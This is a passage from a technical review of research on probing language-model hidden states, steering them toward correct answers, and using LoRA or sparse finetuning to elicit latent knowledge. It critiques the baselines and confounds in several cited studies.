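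*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. A prompt-based probing method reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method compared, although other tests had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

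Researchers still use control tasks but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to a successful answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

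For latent answers, a good score on new facts already rules out memorisation. If a researcher gives each answer a random label as a control, a probe can memorise the labels of the training answers but has to guess on new ones. The control score would then be at chance, and subtracting it would reveal nothing more. The probe could still score well by using clues that also apply to new answers, such as their length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity, the gap between the real and control scores, as a sign that the model represents the property in question.

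### Clues in the visible answer

Villuri and colleagues found clues of this kind when they had models write the conclusions to their logic problems instead of judging them. Probes on the hidden states seemed to predict whether a conclusion was correct, but so did a classifier using ten features of the visible text, including its length, format and completeness. With correctness judged by keywords, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures, and the probe had 0.856.

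The probe looked worse with better labels, which came from two language models that judged the conclusions and agreed in at least 99% of cases. For the 4B model, the ten features then reached 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. Using both together brought no improvement. This is because the probed models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a reader can see without looking inside the model.

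Part of the probe's apparent success also came from the keyword labels, which counted 15.7% of conclusions as correct, compared with 5.5% under the strict standard. A probe that detects wording can predict these labels even if it detects nothing about correctness. Before the answer began, a few measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, also did better than any probe.

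Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment cannot show that the hidden states contain information about correctness, not that the information is absent. To address the problem, they used the one-word judging task, but the plausibility of the supplied conclusions still gave the probe some clues.

The audit is a more serious problem for work that detects errors in free replies, such as that of Orgad and colleagues, than for *Inside-Out*. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared short names given in answer to the same question, so the probe could gain little from question difficulty or half-finished sentences. They also trained classifiers on word frequencies and on averaged token embeddings, which contain no information from the model's layers. On new facts, these classifiers were right in 49.1% to 50.9% of cases, no better than guessing, while the probe was right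 in 64.0%.

These controls do not directly measure an answer's length or format, so the probe could still use either as a shortcut. In the training data, every correct answer matched the dataset's reference answer exactly, while the wrong answers were names as the model wrote them. The reference answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the test also have the dataset's form. If the probe learned to prefer that form, it would rank the added answers too high, which would inflate the 9% figure in particular. One could test this by adding reference answers from other questions as wrong candidates and checking whether the probe ranks them highly too.

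### Labels for the probe but not for the model

Probes learn from thousands of labelled examples, while the model's own answers usually come from a fixed prompt. In *Structured but Silent*, for example, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked what a user's request would require of an AI system with access to tools: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs further processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no further processing, and it changes nothing in the world.

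The linear probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reply. After training on 1,600 labelled requests, they got all three labels right on 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 new requests, across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the same models had to state the labels, after reading the definitions and four examples, they got all three right on only 54% to 69% of requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right and the stated labels were wrong on 29.6% of requests, while the reverse was true on 3.6%.

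Choo and colleagues describe the labels as present in the models but not reliably expressed. However, classifiers that used only the text of the requests were right in 83% to 86% of cases. The best of these, which counted words and short strings of characters, was 18 points more accurate than Llama's stated labels, and Llama's probe was 26 points more accurate. Much of the gap between the probe and the stated labels could therefore come from the 1,600 examples. A classifier learns from them how this scheme assigns labels, for instance that "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user means to book one.

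The hidden states did give the probes an advantage on requests with misleading wording. On 220 such requests, the probes got all three labels right in 58% to 62% of cases, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. One of these requests mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but the request already contains the number it asks for. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the probes had supervision that the model's stated labels lacked, and that another prompt or some training might narrow the gap between the two.

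*Inside-Out* has the same imbalance. Its probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while all three external scores came from the model without further training or worked examples. Gekhman and colleagues also had the models state numerical confidence scores, which did poorly. The paper and its appendices do not compare the probe with a finetuned verifier or one given examples of correct and incorrect answers.

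The paper defines knowledge as hidden only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but it tests only three, none of them trained. It describes its results as a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge. That is true of the internal knowledge, but not of the gap between internal and external scores, which a better external score would reduce.

Two more baselines would make the comparison fairer. One is P(True) with some of the probe's training questions in the prompt as worked examples. The other is a small classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions to combine the three external scores. A finetuned verifier would be a stronger baseline than either, but its success would be harder to interpret because finetuning can add new knowledge to the model as well as elicit what it already holds.

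## Turning a reading of the hidden states into a correct answer

When a linear probe finds a right answer that the model does not give, correcting the model's reply is a separate problem, because later layers may not use the direction the probe reads.

Suppose a probe scores a hidden state h as w·h, and the rest of the network turns the same state into a margin u·h between the right answer and the wrong one. This is a simplification, since the later layers are not linear. Adding αw to the state gives:

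w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖²

u·(h + αw) = u·h + α(u·w)

If u and w are at right angles, u·w is zero, so any amount of steering raises the probe's score without changing the answer. Fitting the probe doesn't prevent this, because it only selects a w that predicts the labels.

One way to turn a probe's reading into an answer is to sample several answers and use the probe to choose among them, leaving the hidden states unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues gained only 2.5 points on average this way. The other two methods are steering the hidden states and training a second model to describe them in words.

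### Steering a model that misses medical hazards

Zhang and colleagues tried two steering vectors, and neither moved Llama 3 away from its prior. In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested a wider range of interventions on a medical triage task. They gave models 400 short patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

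Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised no alarm on 216 of the 256 benign cases. A linear probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two measures aren't comparable. Compared on accuracy, the probe was right on 96% of cases and the model on 70%.

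Even this gap is probably overstated. Many replies gave their advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program did not count. With a refined version of the program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose to 72.9%. The probe's task was also easier than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that used only the source of each case would have an AUC of 0.83. The probe's AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing.

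Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention:

- **Concept steering:** They used a second model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. They tested this on the physician-written hazards, of which Steerling had detected 47 and missed 85.
- **Feature steering:** They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many separate features, and fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at the average level for detected hazards.
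- **Activation patching at layer 22:** They subtracted the average state of the missed hazards from that of the detected ones, scaled the difference to length 1, multiplied it by a strength α and added it to the state of the last token.
- **Truthfulness separator vector at layer 23:** This uses the same formula one layer later.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
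|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set high | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Steerling, random concepts off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
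| Qwen, layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

In Steerling, switching off random concepts corrected more errors than switching off hazard concepts, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Changing the autoencoder features had no effect at all, which is odd because even random directions changed 14 of Qwen's verdicts. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a bug in the code that applied the change would produce the same result.

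Only the difference vectors at high strength did more good than harm, and the paper gives no count of new false alarms on the benign cases. A fixed vector moves every case in the same direction, much as lowering a threshold does. If it had triggered alarms in 24% of the 216 benign cases that Qwen had handled correctly, it would have added about 52 false alarms while correcting 19 hazards. Basu and colleagues also seem to have tested the vectors on the same cases they used to build them, which would make the vectors look more effective than they are.

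The parser affects the vectors too. If the refined parser counts everything the original did, Qwen detected about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards but worded them differently. The difference between the two averages would then partly reflect how Qwen phrases its advice.

Basu and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector at one layer did not repair this model. That finding is narrower than their conclusion that the results suggest fundamental limits to steering. They also did not steer along the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases. The vector at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with that direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

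### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, preprint, July 2026) measures the two directions separately, using 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves. One variant asks how many licence plates have two different letters, then adds that the letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,170 as the answer.

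They trained two probes for each of seven models, using the model's hidden states as it wrote its solution. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was unsolvable. The verbalization probe predicted whether the model would treat it as unsolvable. A larger model judged how the solutions treated the problems, and its verdicts closely matched those of two people. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe correctly predicted from Llama's states that the problem was unsolvable, and the verbalization probe correctly predicted that Llama would answer anyway.

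Across the models, the knowledge probe had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probe 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.26 to 0.65, so the directions are distinct but related. Some of the difference may be noise, since even two probes trained on the same label would not find exactly the same direction.

Prompting mostly affected the verbalization direction. When Gemma 4 31B was told that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's verdict changed on 55.2% of unsolvable problems, and only the knowledge probe's changed on 8.4%. This fits the view that such a prompt changes what the model reports more than what it has worked out.

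Xiros and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and along the two combined. In Qwen3-4B, adding the verbalization or combined vector to every state at high strengths raised the share of solvable problems that the model called unsolvable from about 1% to between 60% and 80%.

To fix this, they added the vector only at tokens where the knowledge probe estimated a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. With this gate, Qwen3-4B rejected more unsolvable problems and far fewer solvable ones. The combined direction worked best in Qwen3-4B, while the knowledge direction alone worked best in Qwen3-30B. The gate also makes it hard to credit the result to the model, because a probe trained on labelled problems determines when to steer.

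The same procedure failed in Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both directions were readable in these models, and the vectors moved the states along them as intended. But the models called no more problems unsolvable than before, at any strength, with or without the gate.

### Realigning the prediction with the knowledge

Xiros and colleagues took the idea of paired probes from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025), where steering worked better. That paper uses a knowledge probe to predict the right option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model will choose. Its method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's.

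With a single score per probe, s_K for knowledge and s_P for prediction, the change is

h′ = h + (s_K − s_P) w_P / ‖w_P‖²

where w_P is the prediction probe's direction. Putting h′ into the prediction probe gives exactly s_K. With several options, the method does this for all of them at once. If the two probes already agree, the state stays the same, whereas a fixed steering vector would push it regardless.

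The table gives accuracy in per cent. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. In the realigned models, the change was applied at six layers.

| Model and test | Original | Fixed vector | Realigned | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
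| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ (age) | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ (religion) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ (age) | 83.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

Llama gained 17 points on two tests, but most other gains were small. The best number of layers varied. On the religion questions, Llama reached 76.5% with three layers but only 68.8% with six. On tests of factual knowledge such as ARC-Challenge, the probe was hardly more accurate than the model, so there was little to correct.

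In about half of the BBQ questions, the right option is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, compared with 38% to 51% for the probe. The probe may have learned from its training labels how often this option is right, and a few worked examples in the prompt might have taught Llama the same thing.

Park and colleagues also tested Qwen without answer options, using the probes they had trained on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, stayed about the same on the age questions (89.7% and 89.9%), and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. Prompting is worth trying first, since Qwen solved 91.6% of the GSM8K problems when it could write freely but only 49.2% when it was steered towards the right option.

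### Models trained to read hidden states

A linear probe answers only the question it was trained on. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (*LatentQA*, December 2024) trained a language model to answer any question about another model's hidden states. This reader was a copy of the model under study, finetuned with LoRA on 16,732 examples. In one example, the original model is told to be a pirate and asked what colour the sky is. The reader gets the hidden states in place of ordinary input, along with a question such as what the model's goal is, and learns to answer "To sail the Seven Seas". Pan and colleagues often withheld the hidden states from the instruction so that the reader could not just copy its words.

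Across six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, the reader was right 32.2 percentage points more often on average than linear probes. The largest gain was on currencies (86.9% against 17.7%), but the probes did better on athletes' positions (75.9% against 65.2%). The figures for the probes came from an earlier paper.

This advantage doesn't show that the hidden states contain more than the probes found. If the states encode only that the text is about Italy, the reader can supply "euro" from its own weights, which a linear probe cannot do. Pan and colleagues credit the reader's "language prior" for its answers to new questions, and warn that training may teach the reader to make things up.

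Another of their tests gives better evidence that the reader reads the hidden states. The model had a hidden instruction to imitate one of 25 scientists. The reader received only the states of the user's message, which did not name the scientist. It identified the scientist 18.7 points more often than GPT-4, which was given the whole dialogue except the instruction, so those states must have contained some information about the instruction.

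A reader can also reconstruct the original text from the states and work out the answer from that text, instead of reading the model's answer. Researchers call this text inversion. Given the states for the 23-letter row, the reader might rebuild the row and count the letters itself. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a test designed to rule this out in *Activation Oracles*. They finetuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and took the states from a prompt that contained only the person's name. They had trained the readers, which they call activation oracles, on the original models, so the readers had never learned these facts.

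The readers answered about 14% of questions correctly for three open models, compared with about 5% for readers without special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The gain suggests the readers can extract facts they don't hold themselves, but the finetuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the readers often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low.

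*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists uncertainty about how far a reader's training generalises as one of the difficulties of LatentQA. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds flaws in the original training data and describes text inversion as a continuing obstacle to evaluation. Its proposed improvements include giving the reader states from several layers and training it on text written by the model under study. These changes may produce better readers, but a correct answer will still need a control like the invented people before it counts as a latent answer of the original model.

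### What separates the successes from the failures

The hard part of correcting a model's output is knowing which answer is right. Rana corrected most errors by shifting late hidden states, but already knew the right answers. In practice, a method needs another way to identify the right answer to each question. KAPPA and the gated steering use a probe for this, whereas the vectors in the triage study pushed every case the same way. A model steered by a probe can therefore repeat the probe's mistakes and shortcuts.

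The direction must also affect the output. Park and colleagues moved the hidden states along the direction that predicts the model's choice, and used the knowledge probe only to decide how far. Using a direction that predicts the output is not enough, since Xiros and colleagues also steered along a direction that predicts the model's verdict and had no success with Gemma and Llama.

The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. Steering improved its choices among four options but did not stop it from answering unsolvable problems. The model only has to name an option in the first task, but in the second it writes a long solution and can revert to its usual behavior at each new token. The tasks differ in other ways too, but Park and colleagues found only small gains without answer options, which fits this explanation.

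When the possible answers are known in advance, steering is often unnecessary. In every row of the multiple-choice table, the knowledge probe alone was at least as accurate as the realigned model. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using their probe to flag cases for human review. For open-ended answers, a probe can't replace the model's reply. Basu and colleagues expect that changing the weights may work there even though steering failed, because it can alter how the model turns its hidden states into text.

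## Choosing which parameters to finetune and how many

Finetuning can make a model's later layers use information they previously ignored. A linear probe leaves those layers unchanged, and a steering vector works only if they already respond to the direction it adds.

LoRA's trained matrices, together called an adapter, combine a probe with a steering vector. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapted layer turns an input x into

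Wx + α(a·x)b

The product a·x reads the input along one direction, as a probe does, and the adapter adds b in proportion to that reading. In the earlier example, steering along the probe's direction w could not change the margin u·h, because w and u were at right angles. If an adapter reads along w and writes along u, the new state is h + α(w·h)u, and the margin becomes

u·h + α‖u‖²(w·h)

The answer now depends on information that only the probe could read before. Training finds both directions by making the right answers in the training data more likely, so the researcher doesn't have to identify them first. But the same training can also teach the model something new, and how easily it does so depends on which parameters the researcher trains, how many, and for how long.

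### Where to put the adapter

An adapter in an early layer can affect everything the later layers compute, so it has the most room to correct an error, but also to add a new procedure. An adapter in a late layer can only rework what the unchanged layers before it have computed. If an adapter at layer 30 of 32 makes a model count correctly on lengths missing from its training data, the first 29 layers must already have done most of the counting. Success with a late adapter is therefore better evidence of a latent answer, even though Zhang and colleagues got their best results from earlier layers.

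They also found that one layer did better than all 32, most clearly on counting, but there is little evidence that a single layer is enough for more varied tasks. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes a method that adapts 8 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, chosen before training using 30 examples. Averaged over 11 tests of common sense and maths, it beat LoRA on all layers at every rank tried. On the maths tests at rank 32, its accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 45.5% for all layers. Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025) changed only the input embeddings. They report competitive results with about 0.0001% of the parameters, which would be some 8,000 in a model of 8 billion. These results suggest that an adapter need not cover the whole network, but they don't show that one layer is enough, because the first method adapted eight layers and a change to the embeddings can alter the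 computation in every later layer.

The choice of matrices within a layer also matters. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full finetuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA on the MLPs alone did about as well as LoRA on the MLPs and attention together. LoRA on attention alone did clearly worse, even with the same number of trained parameters (about 0.25 billion).

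Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, reached a similar result by removing parts of a finished adapter. They had trained a rank-1 LoRA on all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from DeepSeek R1. The model still did better than the original after they removed the adapter's attention parts, but removing the MLP parts instead made it worse than the original on one of three tests. The parts in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effect on the output probabilities. Training those layers alone might not have worked, since the parts of an adapter are trained to work together.

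LoRA on the MLPs and attention of all layers is a reasonable starting point. If this overfits, as it seems to have done on counting, the researcher can try finetuning single layers and choose between them using questions that are not in the final test.

### Rank, learning rate and number of passes

A higher rank lets the adapter read and write along more directions and store more information. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each. Low-rank adapters learned as fast as high-rank ones at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

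The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning, and it changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. It changed so little because LoRA's formula divides by the rank r, which makes the adapter's change to W an average of r rank-1 changes. At the first update, each of these has the same expected size, so the average doesn't grow with r.

A researcher can compare ranks at one learning rate, but should not use that rate for full finetuning. Comparing adapters on one layer with adapters on all layers at the same rate is also risky, because 32 adapters changing together can move the output much further than one. If Zhang and colleagues used their rate of 10⁻⁴ for both, a lower rate might have reduced the overfitting with all layers.

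LoRA can also do worse than full finetuning when batches are large. Thinking Machines trained on 10,000 reasoning examples and found that LoRA fell further behind as the batch size grew, whatever its rank. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training.

The number of epochs, or passes over the data, affects whether a correct answer after finetuning is evidence of elicitation rather than new learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) compares facts that a model showed some latent knowledge of before training, such as an occasional right answer among many samples, with facts it showed no knowledge of. The model learned the first group fastest in epoch 2, at 21.1% of the facts per epoch, and the second group fastest in epoch 4, at 9.7%. By epoch 20 it had learned 98.4% of the first group, but also 69.7% of the second.

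Fast learning in the first few epochs is therefore better evidence of latent knowledge than a high final score. Training for 50 epochs, as Zhang and colleagues did, could easily teach the model answers it did not already hold.

### Training a few random parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) trains far fewer parameters than LoRA usually does. It chooses them at random and tests how few are enough to achieve most of what full finetuning does.

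To train random parameters, a researcher draws a mask m before training, with a 1 for each chosen parameter and a 0 for all others. With simple gradient descent, each update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ gᵢ

where θᵢ is a parameter, gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to it, and η is the learning rate. The mask stays the same throughout, so all other parameters keep their original values. They still take part in the computation, and the chosen parameters learn to make use of them. Random choice is also a competitive method in its own right. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* reports results close to LoRA's when both methods train a similar number of parameters.

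Donoway and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the restricted training recovers:

recovery = (restricted score − original score) / (fully finetuned score − original score)

Ward and colleagues used the same measure for their rank-1 LoRA. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH500 (a broader set of maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

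| Test | Original | Rank-1 LoRA | Full finetuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The competition has 30 problems, so the scores in the first row correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers. LoRA gained eight problems and full finetuning gained eleven, so LoRA recovered 8/11, or 73%, of the full finetuning gain. One more correct answer would have raised this to 82%. The measure is noisy when the test is small or the gap is narrow.

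Donoway and colleagues found that training 10 to 100 random parameters could recover up to 50% of the gap, and that training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%. For comparison, a rank-1 LoRA on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason.

The reported recovery of "up to 50%" is the best result with so few parameters, not a typical one. The number needed for 95% recovery also varied widely, with some cases needing perhaps ten times as many parameters as others. Harder tasks may need more parameters. In experiments on image networks, *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) finds that sorting images into 100 categories required more trainable dimensions than sorting them into ten, although the networks were almost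 the same size.

A logistic curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters k and the recovery R. On a logarithmic scale for k, such a curve has the form

R(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(log₁₀ k − log₁₀ k₅₀)))

where k₅₀ is the number that recovers half the gap and s sets the steepness. Suppose a task needs 100 parameters for 50% and 10,000 for 95%. Then s is about 1.47, and the curve gives 19% for 10 parameters and 81% for 1,000. Getting to 99% would take about 130,000. Most of the gain comes from the first few parameters, and the last few points are expensive.

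Finetuning so few parameters can be so effective partly because some failures are simple to correct. On the logic problems, fitting one threshold corrected most of Qwen3-0.6B's errors. A few parameters may likewise correct a bias towards one answer or get the model to reply in the expected form. That would count as elicitation, but we would learn little from it about the more demanding part of the task. Donoway and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, in which each trained parameter helps encode how to access knowledge the model already has.

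Choosing parameters at random also gives only an upper limit on the number needed, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed an adapter with 13 trained parameters that brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K. The starting model matters here too, because the model family clearly had most of the ability beforehand. With no further training, Qwen2.5 7B did about as well on the version of GSM8K that Park and colleagues used.

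### Why larger models gain more

A few examples can also be enough, but apparently only for large models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes finetuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces. With only 29 traces, the 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially on reasoning tests. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting unseen traces.

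Predicting a reasoning trace is easier than solving the problem, because much of the trace is ordinary phrasing that a small model can learn to imitate. A correct answer requires every important step to be right. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole solution is right 82% of the time. At 90% per step, it is right 12% of the time. Longer reasoning can therefore hurt a small model by adding steps that may fail.

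The study also tested whether larger models gain more only because they have more parameters to train. A rank-1 LoRA with about 10 million trainable parameters still greatly improved the 32B model. That is 0.03% of the full model's parameters and far fewer than the smallest model has in total. The study concludes that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

Larger models may also learn new skills from fewer examples. Even 29 traces contain a lot of text. The 1,000 traces that Ward and colleagues used came to roughly 10 million tokens, so 29 of similar length would contain about 290,000 tokens.

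*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) offers a way to describe the role of size. It models performance after finetuning as

A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss in its original training, D is the amount of finetuning data, and A and B are constants. Larger models usually have a lower L. Performance stays at B until L falls below the threshold E(D), which shifts with the amount of data. A small model may therefore fail with 29 traces and still improve with many more, in which case the failure would not prove that the ability is out of reach.

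These results may be compatible with Donoway and colleagues' finding that their pattern holds across model sizes, because they measured each model against its own fully finetuned version. If full finetuning raises a small model's score by only two points, finetuning a few parameters to gain 1.9 points recovers 95% of the gap. Researchers should always report the size of the gap along with the percentage recovered.

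### When LoRA runs out of room

LoRA can match full finetuning if the adapter has enough capacity for the training data. Thinking Machines found no difference in performance between the two methods on small and medium-sized instruction or reasoning datasets. When a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly than full finetuning but did not plateau.

Earlier results were less favourable to LoRA. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) reports that LoRA at the usual low ranks fell well short of full finetuning on programming and maths, though it better preserved the model's other abilities. The experiments trained on either about 100,000 pairs of prompts and replies or 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA's limited capacity readily explains the shortfall on 20 billion tokens, but less readily explains the shortfall on 100,000 pairs. *Bits That Count* reports that measured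 limits on what a model can absorb predict when LoRA will fall behind.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this capacity in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The table gives the bits stored per trained parameter for a model with 2.2 million parameters.

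| What was trained | Trained parameters | 16,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on attention and MLPs, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLPs, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention and MLPs, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on attention and MLPs, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

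A rank-256 LoRA on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion parameters. At 3.4 bits per parameter, it could store 2.4 billion bits. If the model had only one bit to learn from each of 20 billion training tokens, the total would be about eight times what the LoRA could store.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, because the model learns only whether its own answers were right. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, well within the capacity of a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 3 million parameters. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched full finetuning in these experiments.

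Low-rank adapters don't always work for reinforcement learning, however. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti found that rank-8 adapters, unlike high-rank ones, consistently failed to learn reasoning in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Lack of storage is an unlikely cause, because Tan and colleagues count 1.15 million parameters in a rank-1 LoRA on all linear layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so rank 8 would have about 9 million. Khan and colleagues trained for less than 24 hours on one GPU, and low-rank adapters may need longer.

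Even when LoRA and full finetuning score the same, they may have changed the model differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. An adapter that recovers 95% of the gap may get the right answers in a different way from full finetuning.

### How much a few parameters can still teach

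Training only a few parameters limits memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters of 16 bits each, a total of 208 bits. A number between 1 and 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so the adapter could store the answers to at most 31 counting questions.

Most adapters can store far more than the answers they are trained on. A rank-8 LoRA on one layer of Llama 3 8B has roughly 700,000 parameters, which could hold 1.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The answers to 8,000 counting questions take up only 53,000 bits, so the single-layer adapter that Zhang and colleagues trained could have memorised all its training answers more than twenty times over.

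Getting new answers right requires a rule instead, which can be very short. For example, a table that maps each of the 26 letters to another in any order takes 88 bits, less than half of what 13 parameters can hold. Training might not find such a compact solution, but the number of parameters alone doesn't make it impossible.

The number of finetuned parameters is also a poor measure of capacity. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, an adapter on the MLPs stored 51% more information per parameter than one on attention, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training for 256,000 steps instead of 16,000 increased storage in every row of the table.

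The training objective can also affect how much new information finetuning adds to a model. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with ordinary supervised finetuning and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, supervised finetuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When they planted random two-digit secrets in the training data, supervised finetuning stored 92% of the bits and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely produced a secret by chance and so received no reward for it. Success on hard-to-guess answers is therefore stronger evidence that the model could already produce them when it comes from reinforcement learning than when it comes from supervised finetuning.

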